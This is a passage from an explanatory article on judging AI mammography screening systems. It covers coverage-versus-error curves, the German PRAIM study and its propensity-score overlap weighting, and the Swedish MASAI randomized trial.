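If A's developer reports the error rate at 60% coverage and B's developer reports it at 80%, A's error rate seems to be about half of B's. But the two have the same error rate at 80% coverage, and B's is lower across all the scans. A buyer should compare them at the coverage it intends to use.

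We can also set a maximum error rate and compare coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does for a system that identifies molecules. If a hospital accepts an error rate of at most 4%, it can use B for 60% of the scans or A for 70%, assuming A's 24 errors between 60% and 80% coverage are evenly spread.

A system whose curve is lower everywhere is the better choice at any coverage. When the curves cross, as they do here, people often compare the area under each curve, which is roughly the average error rate over all levels of coverage. That average is 4.0% for A and 4.7% for B, so this comparison favors A even for a hospital that wants the system to read every scan.

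*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that error rates among the kept cases should not be averaged in this way. One problem is that the average weights errors very unevenly. With ten scans, an error on the scan the system is most confident about raises all ten points of the curve and adds 29 times as much to the average as an error on the scan it is least confident about. The average may be useful for research on confidence scores, but a buyer who knows the coverage it needs should ignore it.

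Screening also needs separate curves for missed cancers and false alarms. Only about 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds, so a useless system that marked every scan as normal would have an error rate of about 0.6% at full coverage.

The same threshold can produce different coverage and error rates at another hospital. When Google's system ran in the background at 12 British sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold needed resetting.

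### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Vara's system in daily use. The study, called PRAIM, covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

The system tagged 57% of scans as normal and judged another 1.5% highly suspicious, but radiologists still read every scan and made every decision. Those using Vara's viewer could see the normal tag in their list of scans before opening a scan. If they marked a scan as normal that the system had judged highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net showed them the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider.

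The radiologists could also choose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one. The AI group is the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists submitted the report from Vara's viewer. The control group is the other 201,079 women.

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. Vara's viewer lacked some features that help with suspicious scans, and conferences were easier if everyone had used the same software. As a result, 59.4% of the AI group's scans had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. The control group had a larger share of untagged scans, which were more likely to show cancer, and this made the AI group's crude detection rate look too low.

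The system also scored the control group's scans, without showing the results, so we can standardize by tag. Among scans tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans with AI and 25 in 107,164 without. Among the others, they found 1,659 in 105,848 with AI and 1,177 in 93,915 without. For the middle rows for each outcome below, we applied these rates and the corresponding recall rates to the mix of tags in both groups combined. A recall means a woman has to come back for more tests.

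| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, crude | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, standardized by tag | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers found, weighted by tag and radiologists | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, crude | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, standardized by tag | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, weighted by tag and radiologists | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

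The weighted rows are the main results of Eisemann and colleagues. The 95% interval for the increase in cancers found is 5.7% to 30.8%. For recalls it runs from a 6.5% decrease to a 1.7% increase.

The recall figures show that adjusting for only one of two confounders can mislead. Standardizing by tag alone raised the difference from +16% to +28%, while also adjusting for the radiologist lowered it to −2.5%. The radiologists who used Vara's viewer the most were probably already recalling more women than their colleagues.

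### Weighting by the probability of AI use

Eisemann and colleagues made the adjustment in three steps.

1. They estimated the probability *e* that radiologists would use AI for each scan, given its tag and its "reader set", the particular combination of radiologists who read it. Statisticians call *e* the propensity score.
2. They gave each scan read with AI a weight of 1 − *e*, and each scan read without AI a weight of *e*. Scans that were unlikely to be in the group they ended up in therefore count most. This is called overlap weighting.
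3. They compared the weighted rates of the two groups.

In the next example, which is invented, AI lowers the recall rate by one percentage point for every kind of scan. Pair 1 uses AI for most scans and recalls more women than Pair 2, which seldom uses it.

| Radiologists and tag | Scans with AI | Scans without AI | *e* | Weighted scans in each group | Recalled with AI | Recalled without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
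| Pair 1, normal | 900 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 2% | 3% |
| Pair 1, not normal | 800 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 15% | 16% |
| Pair 2, normal | 200 | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 1% | 2% |
| Pair 2, not normal | 100 | 900 | 0.1 | 90 | 6% | 7% |

The crude recall rates are 7.3% with AI and 5.7% without, so AI seems to increase recalls. In the first row, the 900 scans read with AI get a weight of 0.1 each and the 100 read without it get 0.9 each, so both groups have a weighted total of 90. The two groups' totals also match in the other rows. The weighted recall rates are 6.6% with AI and 7.6% without, which recovers the one-point reduction.

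### The same thing as standardization?

When we estimate *e* separately in each stratum, this weighting is direct standardization with an unusual standard mix. If a stratum has *a* scans with AI and *b* without, its weight in both groups is

*a* × (1 − *e*) = *b* × *e* = *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In the example, the standard mix is therefore 90 : 160 : 160 : 90.

Weighting each scan by the inverse of the probability of the choice actually made (1/*e* with AI, 1/(1 − *e*) without) instead standardizes to all scans together. Each of the 100 scans that Pair 1 read without AI in the first row would then count ten times, so one or two chance recalls among them could noticeably change the result. Overlap weighting avoids this by giving little weight to strata where one group is small, and none where one group is empty.

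The result describes only scans for which radiologists might reasonably have chosen either viewer. If a radiologist always used AI, their scans don't affect the result, even if AI helped that radiologist most.

Estimating probabilities with a model is most useful when there are too many strata to compare one by one. PRAIM had 547 reader sets and two tags, or up to 1,094 strata, averaging about 420 scans and fewer than three cancers each. A model can combine information across strata and use a continuous measure of difficulty without cutting it into bands. For coding agents, we could use the project, the developer and the predicted length of the task to estimate the probability that the developer gives it to one agent rather than another.

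However, the model has to describe the choices well. If some radiologists sorted their scans by tag and others didn't, a model that assumes the tag had the same effect on everyone will give both groups the wrong weights. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary stratification and with inverse weights, leaving out extreme values, and got similar results, so this was probably not a serious problem.

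### Choices that nobody recorded

Weighting cannot correct for a factor that affects which group a scan ends up in if that factor is missing from the data. For example, a radiologist might have opened a scan in Vara's viewer, noticed something odd and switched to the usual viewer to finish the report. The scan would then be in the control group because of what it showed, and two scans with the same tag and the same radiologists would differ in their chance of cancer.

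The normal tag is also a crude measure of suspicion. Among scans without it, the system rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. Weighting by reader set may remove this difference. If it does not, and if the highly suspicious scans contain half of all cancers, the imbalance would explain about 6 percentage points of the 17.6% increase. The researchers could check this by adding the system's score to their model.

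Their other checks are only partly reassuring. The increase was still 17.6% after they also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and whether a third radiologist supervised. A placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect, found an average difference of 0.8%, but the interval runs from −9.9% to +11.6%. The analysis also keeps the model's assumptions, so it cannot detect a reason for the choice that is missing from the model.

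The alerts provide a different kind of evidence. Radiologists found 204 cancers after an alert made them change their minds about a scan. This is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the estimated increase of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That seems too strong, since the second radiologist might have noticed some of them. But the choice of viewer can't easily explain so many changed decisions, so AI probably did increase detection, even if not by 17.6%.

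### The randomized trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) avoided the problem by randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, another company's system decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and marked suspicious areas for them. Two radiologists read every scan in the standard group.

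Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening, the recalls and the radiologists' workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the final results after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

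| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (confidence interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. These crude comparisons need no adjustment, because random assignment balances even unrecorded factors, and the interval accounts for differences that remain by chance. PRAIM's interval is narrower because it had almost five times as many cancers, but it does not account for factors the adjustment model may have left out.

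Because the groups were randomized, they should have had about the same number of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, a bigger gap than chance would normally produce. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would have appeared at the next screening or later, or that would never have caused harm. The trial's results don't yet show how many were of each kind, and all of them count as successes in the sensitivity figure.

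The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more but did not establish a decrease.

MASAI supports PRAIM's conclusion that AI can increase detection, but it does not confirm the 17.6% increase. The two studies used different systems, and MASAI replaced many second readings while PRAIM kept them all. The detection rates with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 in Sweden and 6.7 in Germany, do not show which system was better. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74, and PRAIM covered women aged 50 to 69, so that comparison would at least require standardizing the rates by age.

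A trial like MASAI is also a slow way to choose thresholds, because it tests one arrangement at a time. Leibig and colleagues could compare 16 pairs of thresholds on the same archive, but they had to assume radiologists would accept all the system's confident decisions. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, or 48%.
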